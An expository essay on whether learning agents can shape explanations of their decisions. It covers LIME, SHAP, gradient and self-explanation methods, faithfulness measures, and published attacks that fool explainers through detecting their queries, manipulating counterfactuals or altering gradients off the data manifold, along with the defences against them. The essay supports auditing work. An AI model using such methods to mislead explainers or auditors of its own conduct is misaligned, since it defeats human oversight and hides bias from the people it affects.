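# Can a learning agent shape the explanations produced about it?

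## Explainers, faithfulness and three senses of shaping

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain the outputs of trained systems in terms people can follow. Most current systems learn their behaviour from data and encode it in a large set of numerical parameters that nobody can read as reasons. People who rely on these systems still want reasons, and researchers have developed many methods for supplying them. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) observe in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* that industry mostly uses methods applied after a model has been trained, even for high-stakes tasks such as insurance and loan assessment.

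Readers of such an explanation usually assume that it reflects how the system decides, and that it would change only if the system began to decide differently. This assumption can fail if a developer builds a system whose explanations mislead, or if training distorts the explanations without anyone intending it. Conceivably, a capable system could also take its explainer into account and act accordingly. The evidence for these possibilities differs greatly, so they need separate terms.

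An *agent* is a system that learns how to act or answer from a training signal. Its *policy* is the learned rule that maps what it observes to what it does. An *explainer* is any method or model that produces an account of why the agent gave an output.

Consider a lender that trains an agent to assess loan applications. The training signal is the repayment record of past borrowers. The agent receives an application form and outputs a score, and the lender approves the loan if the score is above zero. The form also contains a protected attribute, or other fields from which the agent can infer one. US law uses that term for traits such as gender, race, age and disability, and most of the world heavily regulates their collection and use. Suppose that the policy is simple enough to write down, with money in units of 10,000:

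score = income − 0.5 × debt − 2 × group − 2.4

The variable *group* equals 1 for members of one protected group and 0 for everyone else. The average applicant earns 40,000 and owes 20,000, and 30 per cent of applicants belong to the group, so the average score is zero. A member of the group who earns 50,000 and owes 16,000 scores −0.2, and the lender refuses the loan. Someone outside the group with the same finances scores 1.8 and gets the loan. A real policy would be a non-linear function of many more inputs, and the applicant would see only the refusal and whatever account an explainer gave of it.

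### How the main explainers work

LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known explainers, need no access to the agent's parameters. An analyst sends the agent inputs, records the outputs and computes an *attribution*, an explanation that scores each input feature by its influence on the output.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). The analyst takes one application and makes many copies of it, each with randomly chosen features switched off, and the agent scores every copy. The analyst then fits a linear model with only a few features to those scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and reads the coefficients as the explanation. In symbols, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the agent, π is the weighting by closeness, L is the weighted squared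 gap between f and g over the altered copies, and Ω is a penalty on complexity. The explanation describes the agent near this one application, so a feature can matter there but not in general, or the reverse.

An analyst can switch off a word in a text by dropping it, or a patch of an image by greying it out. A loan application has no blank setting for age or income, so the analyst has to substitute other values, and these may combine into an applicant who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years in the same job. An *off-distribution input* is one unlike those the agent encounters in training and use. The agent's answer to it may have little to do with how the agent treats real applicants.

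SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) scores features using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write an output as a base value φ₀, the agent's average output, plus one term φᵢ for each feature. To find φᵢ, the analyst reveals the features one at a time and records how much the expected output changes when feature i is revealed. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, define φᵢ as the average of that change over all possible orders.

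The order in which features are added matters when they interact. For example, an agent might refuse only applicants who both have high debt and belong to the group. When such an applicant is compared with one who has neither feature, whichever feature is added second gets all the credit for the refusal, so averaging over both orders gives each feature half. Lundberg and Lee prove that no other additive attribution meets three conditions together: the terms add up to the agent's output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

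For a linear policy with independent features, the calculation simplifies to φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), the feature's weight times its distance from the average. The refused applicant gets +1.0 for income, +0.2 for debt and −1.4 for group, which sum to −0.2. For a non-linear agent, the number of feature combinations to evaluate doubles with each added feature, so analysts estimate the values by sampling or weighted regression. They also need substitute values for the features not yet revealed. Lundberg and Lee define these as averages over the values that usually accompany the known features, but the practical approximations often treat features as independent and so evaluate impossible applicants again.

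Gradient explanations do require access to the agent's internals. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes the derivative of an image classifier's class score with respect to every pixel and displays the magnitudes as a *saliency map*. In a linear model, the size of a weight shows how important its pixel is. The paper extends this idea to a deep network by approximating it near a given image I₀ with a linear function, S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w is the derivative at I₀. A single backward pass produces the whole map. For the loan policy, the derivatives are 1, −0.5 and −2 for every applicant. SHAP gives group membership a value of −1.4 for a member and +0.6 for a non-member, while the gradient is −2 for both, because a gradient measures sensitivity to a small change and SHAP measures the difference from an average.

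A *surrogate* is a simpler model that an analyst fits to imitate the agent and then examines in its place. The analyst collects inputs, labels them with the agent's decisions, and trains a short decision tree or a list of if-then rules on those labels. LIME's linear model is a surrogate that covers only inputs close to the one being explained. A global surrogate has to cover every input, and Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* that these are often either unreadable or too crude to represent the original.

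A *co-trained explainer* learns its parameters jointly with those of a model that uses or scores its explanations. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016), a component called the generator selects words from a text, and a second component, the encoder, predicts the label from those words alone. The generator gets no annotations showing which words are right. Both components are trained on one loss function, which adds the squared prediction error, a penalty for each selected word, and a penalty for each break in the selection, which favours whole phrases over scattered words. In the lending case, a generator would pass the deciding model a few fields of the form and withhold the rest.

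This design is attractive because the prediction cannot depend on the content of words the encoder never received, but it can still depend on which words the generator chose. For example, the generator might pass on the postcode for every refusal and the job title for every approval, so that the choice of field reveals the verdict whatever the field contains. This is known as *encoding*, where the explanation conveys the answer through a code instead of showing the evidence. Madsen and colleagues list it as a known hazard of joint training.

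An agent that produces language can write its own explanation, called a *self-explanation*. The term includes any reasoning the agent writes before its answer, which Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats separately under its usual name, chain of thought. The lender might ask a language model for a decision and a paragraph of reasons. Madsen and colleagues point out that the same weights produce both, so the paragraph could in principle draw on everything that went into the decision. But developers train models to write such paragraphs using examples from human annotators, who could not see the agent's workings. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, adds that asking for an explanation may change the decision.

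### Faithfulness, plausibility and fidelity

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the computation that produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that it has to be a matter of degree, because an explanation approximates the agent and so loses information, and for any method somebody will eventually find inputs on which the explanation and the agent diverge. Faithfulness also concerns the agent rather than the world. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, separate predictive accuracy (how well a model fits the data) from descriptive accuracy (how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned). If the loan agent wrongly treats group membership as a sign of default, a faithful explanation reproduces that mistake.

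*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation looks to a reader. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it as independent of whether the explanation is faithful and whether the prediction was correct. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator that learns from explanations people have written. Suppose the lender trains one on the notes of its former loan officers, and for the refused applicant it outputs "existing debt too high for this income". Any loan officer would accept that explanation. But it is unfaithful, because this applicant owes less than average, the debt term raised the score by 0.2, and the lender would have approved someone with the same finances outside the group. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that being plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination when, for instance, a judge mistakes the explanation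 of a reoffending forecast for the model's actual reasoning.

They also rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness, since anyone able to judge would already understand the model and need no explanation. Usefulness doesn't show that an explanation is faithful either. Sun lists *utility*, meaning whether an explanation helps users reach their goal, as a separate quality. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with an imaginary explainer that highlights random content words when the agent is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would find the content words more convincing, so they would trust the agent in the right cases and make better decisions, even though no highlighted item had influenced any output.

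*Fidelity* measures how closely a surrogate or explanation agrees with the agent's outputs on a chosen set of inputs, usually as the share of inputs on which the two give the same decision. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that 90 per cent agreement leaves a tenth of the explanations wrong. Rudin sees a deeper problem, which is that a surrogate with almost perfect agreement may use entirely different features from the model. Most models that forecast reoffending rely on age and criminal history and do not use race explicitly. Both features correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate with a rule about race can match the forecasts closely while computing something else. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary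 tool in the US justice system, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

In the lending case, the same gap could hide a dependence on the protected attribute. Suppose a set of postcodes correctly predicts whether an applicant belongs to the group for 950 of 1,000 past applicants. A surrogate that keeps the lender's formula but replaces *group* with those postcodes will agree with the agent on at least these 950. Its reader would conclude that the lender penalises an area. Only applicants whose group membership the postcodes misidentify can reveal the difference, so a fidelity figure means little without a description of the inputs used to measure it.

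Researchers disagree about how far matching behaviour is evidence of matching computation. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the literature relies on what they call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Researchers who accept it can show that an explainer is unfaithful by producing two models with identical decisions and different explanations. Rudin's example counts against the assumption wherever data are limited, because correlated inputs let different computations produce the same predictions. Even two programs that agree on every possible input can reach their answers by different steps. *From Plausible to Actionable* raises a further difficulty for language models, which may give different answers and different explanations when they receive the same input twice.

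Work on self-explanations has nonetheless moved towards behavioural definitions, which at least permit measurement. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserts an extra factor into a prompt and counts the explanation as faithful if it mentions that factor exactly when the factor changes the decision. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict the agent's answers to related inputs. Both definitions can count a flawed explanation as faithful. If group membership lowers a wealthy applicant's score by two points but the loan is still approved, an explanation that omits the penalty passes the mention test. The prediction test depends on which related inputs the observer faces, and the postcode surrogate would help an observer predict the decision for nearly every real applicant.

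### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Some explanations select part of the input as the evidence for a decision. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, scores such selections with two quantities. Let m(x) be the probability that the agent assigns to its chosen answer on the full input x, and let r be the selected part.

- *Sufficiency* means that the selected part is enough to recover the prediction, so m(r) stays close to m(x). The measure is m(x) − m(r), and a small value is good.
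- *Comprehensiveness* means that what is left after removing the selected part is not enough to recover the prediction, so m(x without r) falls well below m(x). The measure is m(x) − m(x without r), and a large value is good.

Conventions vary: *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reverses the sufficiency measure so that a higher number is better.

Suppose a version of the loan agent gives a 0.90 probability of refusal, and the explanation selects the fields group and debt. The probability is 0.85 with only those two fields and 0.40 without them. The sufficiency gap is therefore 0.05 and the comprehensiveness gap is 0.50, so both conditions hold. One condition can hold without the other. If the form also contains a postcode that carries the same information as group, selecting group alone may be sufficient, but it is not comprehensive, because the agent still refuses on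 the basis of the postcode when group is removed. Attributions score every feature, so DeYoung and colleagues treat the highest-scoring features as the selection and average the result over several cut-off points.

Like fidelity, both measures are conditions on outputs. Both require the agent to respond to forms with fields missing, which may well be off-distribution. They also depend on the underlying model, as *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* notes, so the same selection can score well with one agent and badly with another. A separate worry is that they may lose their meaning once developers optimise for them.

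### A change in the explainer or a change in the agent

An explanation depends on an explainer E, an agent f and an input x, so we can write it as E(f, x). If the lender's explanations stop mentioning group membership, the cause may be a change in E, with f unchanged. The analyst may have switched from SHAP to gradients, or chosen new stand-in values for missing features. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) describe a deliberate change of this kind in *Fairwashing*, their term for promoting the false impression that a model respects some ethical value. Their method leaves an unfair model unchanged and searches through many rule lists that imitate it until it finds one that looks fair and still has high fidelity.

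Alternatively, f changes and E does not. If the lender retrains the agent to ignore group membership, the explanation should change. A changed explanation is more suspicious if the retrained agent makes the same decisions as before. But the new agent may use postcode instead of group membership, which hardly alters its decisions on real applicants, and an explanation that cites postcode would then be correct. To show that something has distorted the explanation, an investigator needs reason to think that both the outputs and the computation stayed the same, or that the computation changed in a way the new explanation misdescribes.

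LIME, SHAP and surrogate explainers are separate from the model they explain, so an investigator can freeze one component and vary the other. This is harder with co-trained explainers and self-explanations. Co-training updates an explanation generator and the model that depends on it in the same run, and a language model uses the same weights to produce both its decision and its reasons.

### Shaping by design, by training and by choice

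An explanation is *shaped by design* when a person who builds the model or the explainer deliberately distorts it. The lender might add a term to the training objective that penalises any attribution to group membership, or choose a surrogate that makes the model look fairer, as in fairwashing. Evidence for this would be a record of the aim, such as code, a training objective or internal messages. Researchers sometimes build misleading models themselves, which shows that such models can exist and that a given explainer fails to expose them, but not whether any lender has deployed one.

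An explanation is *shaped by training* when optimisation alters it without anyone having aimed at that result. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) study how AI systems might manipulate people without any designer intending it. They say an incentive for a behaviour exists if the behaviour raises the reward, or lowers the loss, that the system receives in training. Suppose reviewers give the loan agent higher marks for explanations they find acceptable. The agent then has an incentive to leave out group membership, but it may not act on that incentive. Carroll and colleagues mention limited data, insufficient training, low capacity and convergence to a local optimum as reasons a system may never pursue an incentive.

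Evidence for shaping by training therefore has to come from a comparison. An investigator would train agents from the same starting point, with and without the suspected pressure, and check whether their explanations diverge while the way they make decisions stays the same. A model built to mislead cannot replace this comparison, because its builder searched for misleading parameters using an objective written for that purpose. Ordinary training follows a different objective and may never come near those parameters.

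*Shaping by choice* requires an agent that takes the explainer into account. It corresponds to what Carroll and colleagues call intent, which applies when it makes sense to describe a system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that using the word implies nothing about moral status and does not relieve designers of responsibility. One definition they review, modelled on criminal law, requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and stood to benefit. The loan scorer does not meet the foresight condition, because application forms contain no information about an explainer. A language model that has information about its reviewers and their methods might meet the definition.

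Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system's behaviour looks planned if the system adjusts it to keep or increase its influence on a person. To test for this kind of adaptation with explanations, an investigator could remove the explainer, or replace it with one that works on different principles, and see whether the agent changes its behaviour to leave the same impression. Signs inside the network that the agent represents the explainer and its effects would strengthen the case for planning.

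Shaping by training does not provide such evidence by itself. Training can favour parameters that happen to mislead an explainer, just as it favours any others that raise reward, and the result may be a fixed habit that persists when the explainer is gone. A single switch in behaviour is not enough either, since a developer can program a model to respond differently to the queries that LIME or SHAP sends. A better test is to use an unfamiliar explainer that neither the developer nor the training has prepared the agent for.

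## How a model can be built to mislead LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP query an agent with altered copies of real inputs, many of them unrealistic. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* how a dishonest developer can exploit this. For example, a lender's model that recognises the altered copies can apply one rule to them and another to real applications, so that the explanation describes a rule never used on applicants.

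### A classifier with two rules

The attack assumes an owner who wants to deploy a biased classifier f, and a regulator who can send it inputs but cannot look inside. The owner also has a sample of real data and an innocuous-looking classifier ψ. The owner combines the two into a new classifier e:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

A detector decides which rule applies. To train it, the owner copies each real record, alters the copies as LIME or SHAP would, labels the originals "real" and the copies "altered", and fits an ordinary classifier to the labels. Telling the two apart is not hard. When Slack and colleagues reduced real criminal records and LIME's altered copies to two dimensions, the two sets had visibly different distributions.

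In the lending case, f is the formula that subtracts two points if the applicant belongs to the protected group. Suppose the form also has fields for age and years in the current job, which f does not use. The lender picks ψ = income − 0.5 × debt − 3 as the innocuous rule, which does not use group membership and also gives the average applicant a score of zero. The group member who earns 50,000 and owes 16,000 is 34 years old and has held the same job for six years. The detector classifies this form as real, so f scores it at −0.2 and the lender refuses the loan.

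An analyst now runs LIME on the refusal. LIME generates altered copies of the application, some of them implausible, such as a 34-year-old with 25 years in the job or a 19-year-old with ten. If the detector catches every copy, ψ scores them all. Changing the group field doesn't affect ψ's score, so LIME's linear model gives that field a coefficient of zero, and income and debt appear to explain the refusal entirely. The linear model also fits the copies' scores perfectly, so the analyst can't detect the problem by measuring its fidelity.

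SHAP is harder to mislead because its values must add up to the difference between this applicant's score and the average. For the honest version of the agent, they were +1.0 for income, +0.2 for debt and −1.4 for group. With the two-rule classifier, ψ scores every partly filled form, and the score rises towards 1.2 as the analyst reveals income and debt. When the last field is filled in, the form matches the real one, so f scores it instead and the score falls by an extra 1.4. SHAP attributes that drop to whichever field was revealed last. Each of the five fields comes last in a fifth of the orders, so each receives −0.28 of the drop. The analyst sees +0.72 for income, −0.08 for debt, and −0.28 each for group, age and years in the job. Part of the group penalty is still visible, but group now looks no more important than age and years in the job, which the lender never used.

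### What the experiments found

Slack and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets, which covered 6,172 defendants with COMPAS scores, 1,994 US communities with their violent crime rates, and 1,000 German loan applicants. To make f as discriminatory as possible, they had it use only race for the first two datasets and only gender for the third. As decoys, ψ used one or two artificial features unrelated to race for the COMPAS and crime data, and the loan rate as a share of income for the German data. The detector was a random forest, a standard classifier that combines many decision trees (100 in this case).

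The first three numeric columns show the share of test cases in which the attack moved the protected feature out of first place in the explanation. The last column shows the share in which the classifier built to fool SHAP made the same decision as f.

| Dataset | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys | Agreement with f (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
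| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | not tested | 80% |

The attack worked almost completely against LIME. In one COMPAS case, the coefficient for race went from −0.42 to zero, and the decoy received a coefficient of 0.42. The attack was less effective against SHAP, which still ranked race first in about a third of COMPAS cases when there were two decoys. Slack and colleagues attribute this difference to the rule that SHAP values must sum to a fixed total for each prediction, which tends to spread credit over several features.

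The LIME versions also agreed with f on every test case, so they were as biased as the original. The SHAP versions were less biased. On the crime data, agreement was 75 per cent, but a decoy that takes the values 0 and 1 at random agrees with f half the time by chance. This implies that the detector sent about half of the real communities to ψ. For those communities the decoy did determine the output, so an explanation that named it was correct. The flaw seems to lie in that detector rather than in the method, since *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) reports 97 to 99 per cent agreement from a rerun of the attack on the same data.

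Slack and colleagues also varied the quality of the detector on the COMPAS data. They measured it by the F1 score, which combines missed copies and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1. LIME resisted weak detectors but became very vulnerable once F1 passed about 0.8. SHAP started to become vulnerable at about 0.45 and grew gradually more so as F1 rose, but only a very accurate detector hid race completely.

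The attacker also needs to know which explainer to expect. Classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and those built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. But when the attacker knew the explainer, the attack worked equally well after the researchers changed how LIME weights nearby copies or how many typical records SHAP draws its substitute values from. An auditor would therefore gain more by keeping the choice of explainer secret than by adjusting the settings of one the lender expects.

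### Manipulating counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* tells a refused applicant what would have to change for them to be approved. In the lending example, the applicant needs an income just above 52,000, while someone outside the group with the same debt needs one just above 32,000. Auditors can therefore look for discrimination by comparing the average size of the change each group must make, which researchers call the cost of recourse.

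Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, hid such a difference without a detector or a second rule. Many algorithms find a counterfactual x′ for an applicant x by minimising

λ(f(x′) − 1)² + d(x, x′)

where f(x′) is the model's probability of approval, d is the size of the change, and λ sets the balance between the two. The search starts at the applicant's own record and moves downhill step by step. It can get stuck in a local minimum, a point where every small step makes things worse although a much better solution lies elsewhere.

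The researchers trained a neural network together with a small shift δ, which the lender can add to an applicant's record. The training objective rewarded accurate predictions. It also rewarded the network if both groups needed equally large changes to get a loan when the search started from their real records, but the favoured group needed much smaller changes when it started from the shifted records. In their loan example, the shift changes a man's age by half a year. An auditor who runs the algorithm on the original records finds that men and women need changes of similar size. The lender can add the shift to men's records first and offer them an easier route to a loan.

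The largest effect came on the crime data with a widely used search algorithm. The average cost was 35.7 for the protected group and 35.3 for the rest, but the shift cut the cost for the rest to 1.8, a twentyfold reduction. In the other seven combinations of algorithm and dataset, the reduction ranged from about twofold to 4.5-fold. Accuracy stayed within about three percentage points of an ordinary network's. With one algorithm on the crime data, the costs were 49.6 and 42.6 even without the shift, a gap that a careful auditor might notice.

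The explanation the auditor reads is partly true, because the recommended changes would win approval. They mislead only because a reader assumes they are close to the smallest changes that would work. More realistic inputs would not expose the trick, since the shifted records differ so little from real ones. Starting the search from a randomly disturbed point was a better defense and cut the advantage on the crime data from 20.1-fold to 1.2-fold. Searching over fewer features and using a smaller network also weakened the attack, although the smaller network was less accurate. The attack assumes that the lender knows which algorithm the auditor will use, and Slack and colleagues leave open whether it would work against a different one.

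A lender may be able to shape explanations without altering the model. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that one decision often has several valid counterfactuals, so a provider can pick whichever suits its interests.

### Defences based on more realistic inputs

The two-rule classifier fails if its detector cannot tell altered copies from real records. In *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling*, Saito, Capel and colleagues (2020) replaced LIME's random noise with a generative adversarial network, which is trained to produce synthetic records that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Against a detector trained on ordinary LIME copies, this version of LIME ranked race first in 99.9 per cent of COMPAS cases, while ordinary LIME never did.

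In that test, the attacker did not know about the defence. When Saito and colleagues gave the attacker the same generator that the defence uses, the figure fell to 84 per cent on COMPAS and from 61 to 29 per cent on the German data. On the crime data, the defence ranked the protected feature first in only 6 or 7 per cent of cases, whether or not the attacker had the generator, but ranked it in the top ten of 100 features in more than 80 per cent.

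Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, also gave the attacker access to the improved generators. Their title refers to the scandal over diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Their best generator, built from random decision trees, made LIME much harder to fool on the COMPAS and German data but again not on the crime data. They suspect this is because of how the crime features depend on each other. Many are shares of one population and must sum to one, so a detector can spot generated records whose shares do not. IME, an older method that also estimates Shapley values, resisted the attack fairly well without any changes.

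Another approach is to choose SHAP's substitute values more carefully. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, give more weight to records that resemble the applicant, so that when SHAP replaces a 34-year-old's years of employment, the substitute values come mostly from similar people. This makes more of the queries realistic, which weakens the attack. But the explanation then compares the applicant with similar people instead of with everyone, and all the attributions approach zero as the neighbourhood shrinks.

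A stricter version fills in each missing field with values that occur alongside the known ones. This removes impossible applicants but creates a different error, which Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) describe in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*. Suppose that postcode reveals group membership exactly, and that the lender's formula uses only group. Learning the postcode then changes the expected score as much as learning the group, so the method splits the −1.4 evenly between the two and assigns −0.7 to postcode, which the formula doesn't use. Taufiq and colleagues propose setting fields independently, as ordinary SHAP does, and then discarding the unrealistic combinations. The auditor needs a classifier that recognises realistic records to do this, much like the attacker's detector.

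### Checking the answers and combining explainers

Carmichael and Scheirer look for signs of the switch between rules. Their method compares the model's output for each altered copy with its outputs for the most similar real records. An ordinary model usually gives similar outputs for similar inputs, whereas the two-rule classifier's output for a copy often differs from its outputs for the neighbouring records. The method detected every attack on the three datasets without a false alarm, and discarding suspicious copies brought the explanations close to what they would have been without the attack. For LIME, however, the detection threshold had to lie between 0.11 and 0.12, compared with 0 to 0.12 for SHAP, and an auditor examining an unfamiliar model would not know the right value in advance.

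In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) combine the two explainers by multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. They hoped to benefit from both LIME's resistance to weak detectors and SHAP's gradual failure against strong ones. They first reproduced the COMPAS attack with nearly identical results. The combined method's accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined more slowly than LIME's.

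This is a modest gain. LIME alone resists the attack up to roughly the same point, and attackers can do far better than 0.75. In Carmichael and Scheirer's experiments, the detector aimed at LIME classified 99 per cent of COMPAS inputs correctly, averaged over real and altered ones. Multiplying the scores also creates a weakness, because a zero from either explainer makes the product zero. A lender that drives LIME's score for race to zero removes race from the combined explanation, whatever score SHAP gives it. Chauhan and colleagues tested only detectors designed for LIME or SHAP and acknowledge that they did not build one for SHLIME. Their result is therefore little evidence of how well SHLIME would resist a lender who knows which method the auditor uses.

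Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, test explanations against real records instead of altered inputs. Their check, AXE, finds records with similar values for the feature that an explanation ranks first, then tests whether the model's decisions on those records predict the decision in question. Across ten versions of the attack, AXE always scored the explanation that named the protected feature above those that named a decoy. Two common scores alter inputs and measure how much the output changes. One failed in three of the ten cases and the other in seven, so a classifier that fools the explainer can also fool a test of the explanation.

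Rawal and colleagues wrote the competing explanations by hand, and their decoys predicted the model's decisions much less well than the protected feature did. A decoy that tracked the protected feature more closely would be harder to catch, because AXE measures how well a feature predicts the decision, not whether the model uses it. For example, if postcode correctly indicated group membership for 95 per cent of applicants, it would score almost as well as group membership itself.

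### What a defence must assume about the data

All these defences except SHLIME depend on an accurate picture of real applicants. A generator has to capture the links between fields at least as well as the attacker's detector does. Carmichael and Scheirer's method needs representative records collected by the auditor, and AXE needs enough real cases to find close matches. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja argue that the law should require access to the training data of sensitive models. They add that even a few cases where the deception fails would be enough to raise an alarm.

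Access helps an auditor only if the data have not been manipulated. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022) describes an attack that leaves the model unchanged and biases the choice of records that SHAP uses for comparison. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies how a company could doctor the dataset it gives an auditor so that its model appears to meet fairness standards. An auditor who relies on the lender's own sample could therefore use a sound explainer and still reach the wrong conclusion.

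Using realistic inputs does not prevent every attack. *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (2024) describes attacks that exploit the averaging in Shapley values by rearranging a model's outputs so that the averages stay the same. SHAP as analysts usually compute it can detect some of these attacks.

### Deliberate design and ordinary training

In all these cases, people designed the model to shape its explanations. The experiments show that a model can decide by race alone while LIME gives race no weight, but they don't show that ordinary training would produce such a model.

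Ordinary training penalises mistakes on real records, so it does little to fix a model's answers about impossible applicants. Taufiq and colleagues note that a model could match the truth perfectly on all realistic data and still have badly misleading Shapley values, because it behaves differently elsewhere. An explanation can be wrong, then, even without an attacker. But nothing in ordinary training pushes such errors towards hiding the protected attribute, and they could just as easily exaggerate its role. A lender that trains only on repayment records never shows the agent an explainer's queries or rewards it for answering them differently.

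## Why gradient explanations can change while behaviour stays the same

The classifier with two rules misleads LIME and SHAP because both explainers send it altered copies of an application. A gradient explanation instead uses the derivative of the agent's output at the applicant's real record, so there are no altered copies to detect. But a derivative describes how the output would respond if a feature changed slightly, and some of those changes never occur among real applicants. Training does not determine how the agent responds to them, so a developer can set that response freely.

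### Two models that agree on all the data

Suppose every record has two features, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is always zero. Compare two models:

g = x₁

h = x₁ + 10x₂

The models g and h give the same output for every record, so no test on real data can distinguish them. But the gradient of g is (1, 0) and the gradient of h is (1, 10), so a saliency map gives x₂ no weight for g and 10/11 of the weight for h.

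Fields on real forms are often tied together by a rule. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that approves a loan when 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income is above zero. Gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and income runs from 0 to 1. The gradient puts 90 per cent of the weight on gender. The bank then adds a field for taxes paid, which always equal 40 per cent of income. Since 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, and gender's share of the total weight, ignoring signs, falls below 0.1 per cent.

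A woman with an income of 0.5 scores −0.85 under both versions, and the bank refuses her. If an analyst multiplies each weight by the feature's value, as some gradient methods do, the results for the new version are 200.05 for income, −200 for taxes and −0.9 for gender. A careful auditor might wonder why two such large terms almost cancel. Ordinary SHAP has the same weakness here, because for a linear model it multiplies the same weights by each feature's distance from its average.

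### The general result

Anders and colleagues prove that a developer has this freedom whenever the data vary in far fewer ways than there are features. Such data lie on a *manifold*, which is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent that looks flat up close. A small step from a data point in a *tangent direction* stays on the manifold or very near it. In the two-model example, the manifold is the line x₂ = 0, so the x₁ direction is tangent to it and the x₂ direction is perpendicular.

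*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) describes the same idea in terms of hidden causes. If d hidden causes generate the data, a record can change in d directions and remain realistic. For instance, a handwritten digit can become more slanted or thicker, but changing only one pixel usually gives an image that nobody would produce by hand.

Let D be the number of features and d the dimension of the manifold. Take any classifier g with bounded derivatives, and any target map t that the developer would like an analyst to see. Then there is another classifier g̃ with two properties:

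- g̃(x) = g(x) at every point on the manifold, so both have the same training and test error.
- The mean squared difference between the gradient of g̃ and the target t is at most d/D, with both scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

The proof chooses local coordinates so that the first d run along the manifold and the others are zero on it. At any nearby point, the new classifier equals g with the perpendicular coordinates set to zero, plus a term tᵢxᵢ for each of those coordinates. The added terms are zero on the data, but they make the derivative in each perpendicular direction i exactly tᵢ. The model h = x₁ + 10x₂ is the simplest case. On a curved manifold, the construction is done patch by patch, and a standard technique blends the patches smoothly. The developer controls every component of the gradient except the d tangent ones. Each of those can miss its target by at most 1, so the average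 squared miss is at most d/D.

With two features and a one-dimensional manifold, that bound is 1/2, which is weak. For digit images with 1,024 pixels and ten underlying factors, it is below 0.01. However, the theorem proves only that such a function exists. A network of a given size may not be able to represent it, and training may not find it.

Anders and colleagues therefore tried to build such networks for three standard image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). They copied an ordinary classifier and fine-tuned the copy with a loss that penalised both differences from the original's outputs and differences between the copy's explanations and a picture of the number 42. On test images, the explanations matched the 42 with a structural similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. Accuracy fell by at most a quarter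 of a percentage point on the first two datasets and by up to 0.9 points on CIFAR10, where the original scored 92.5 per cent. The agreement was close but not exact, unlike in the theorem.

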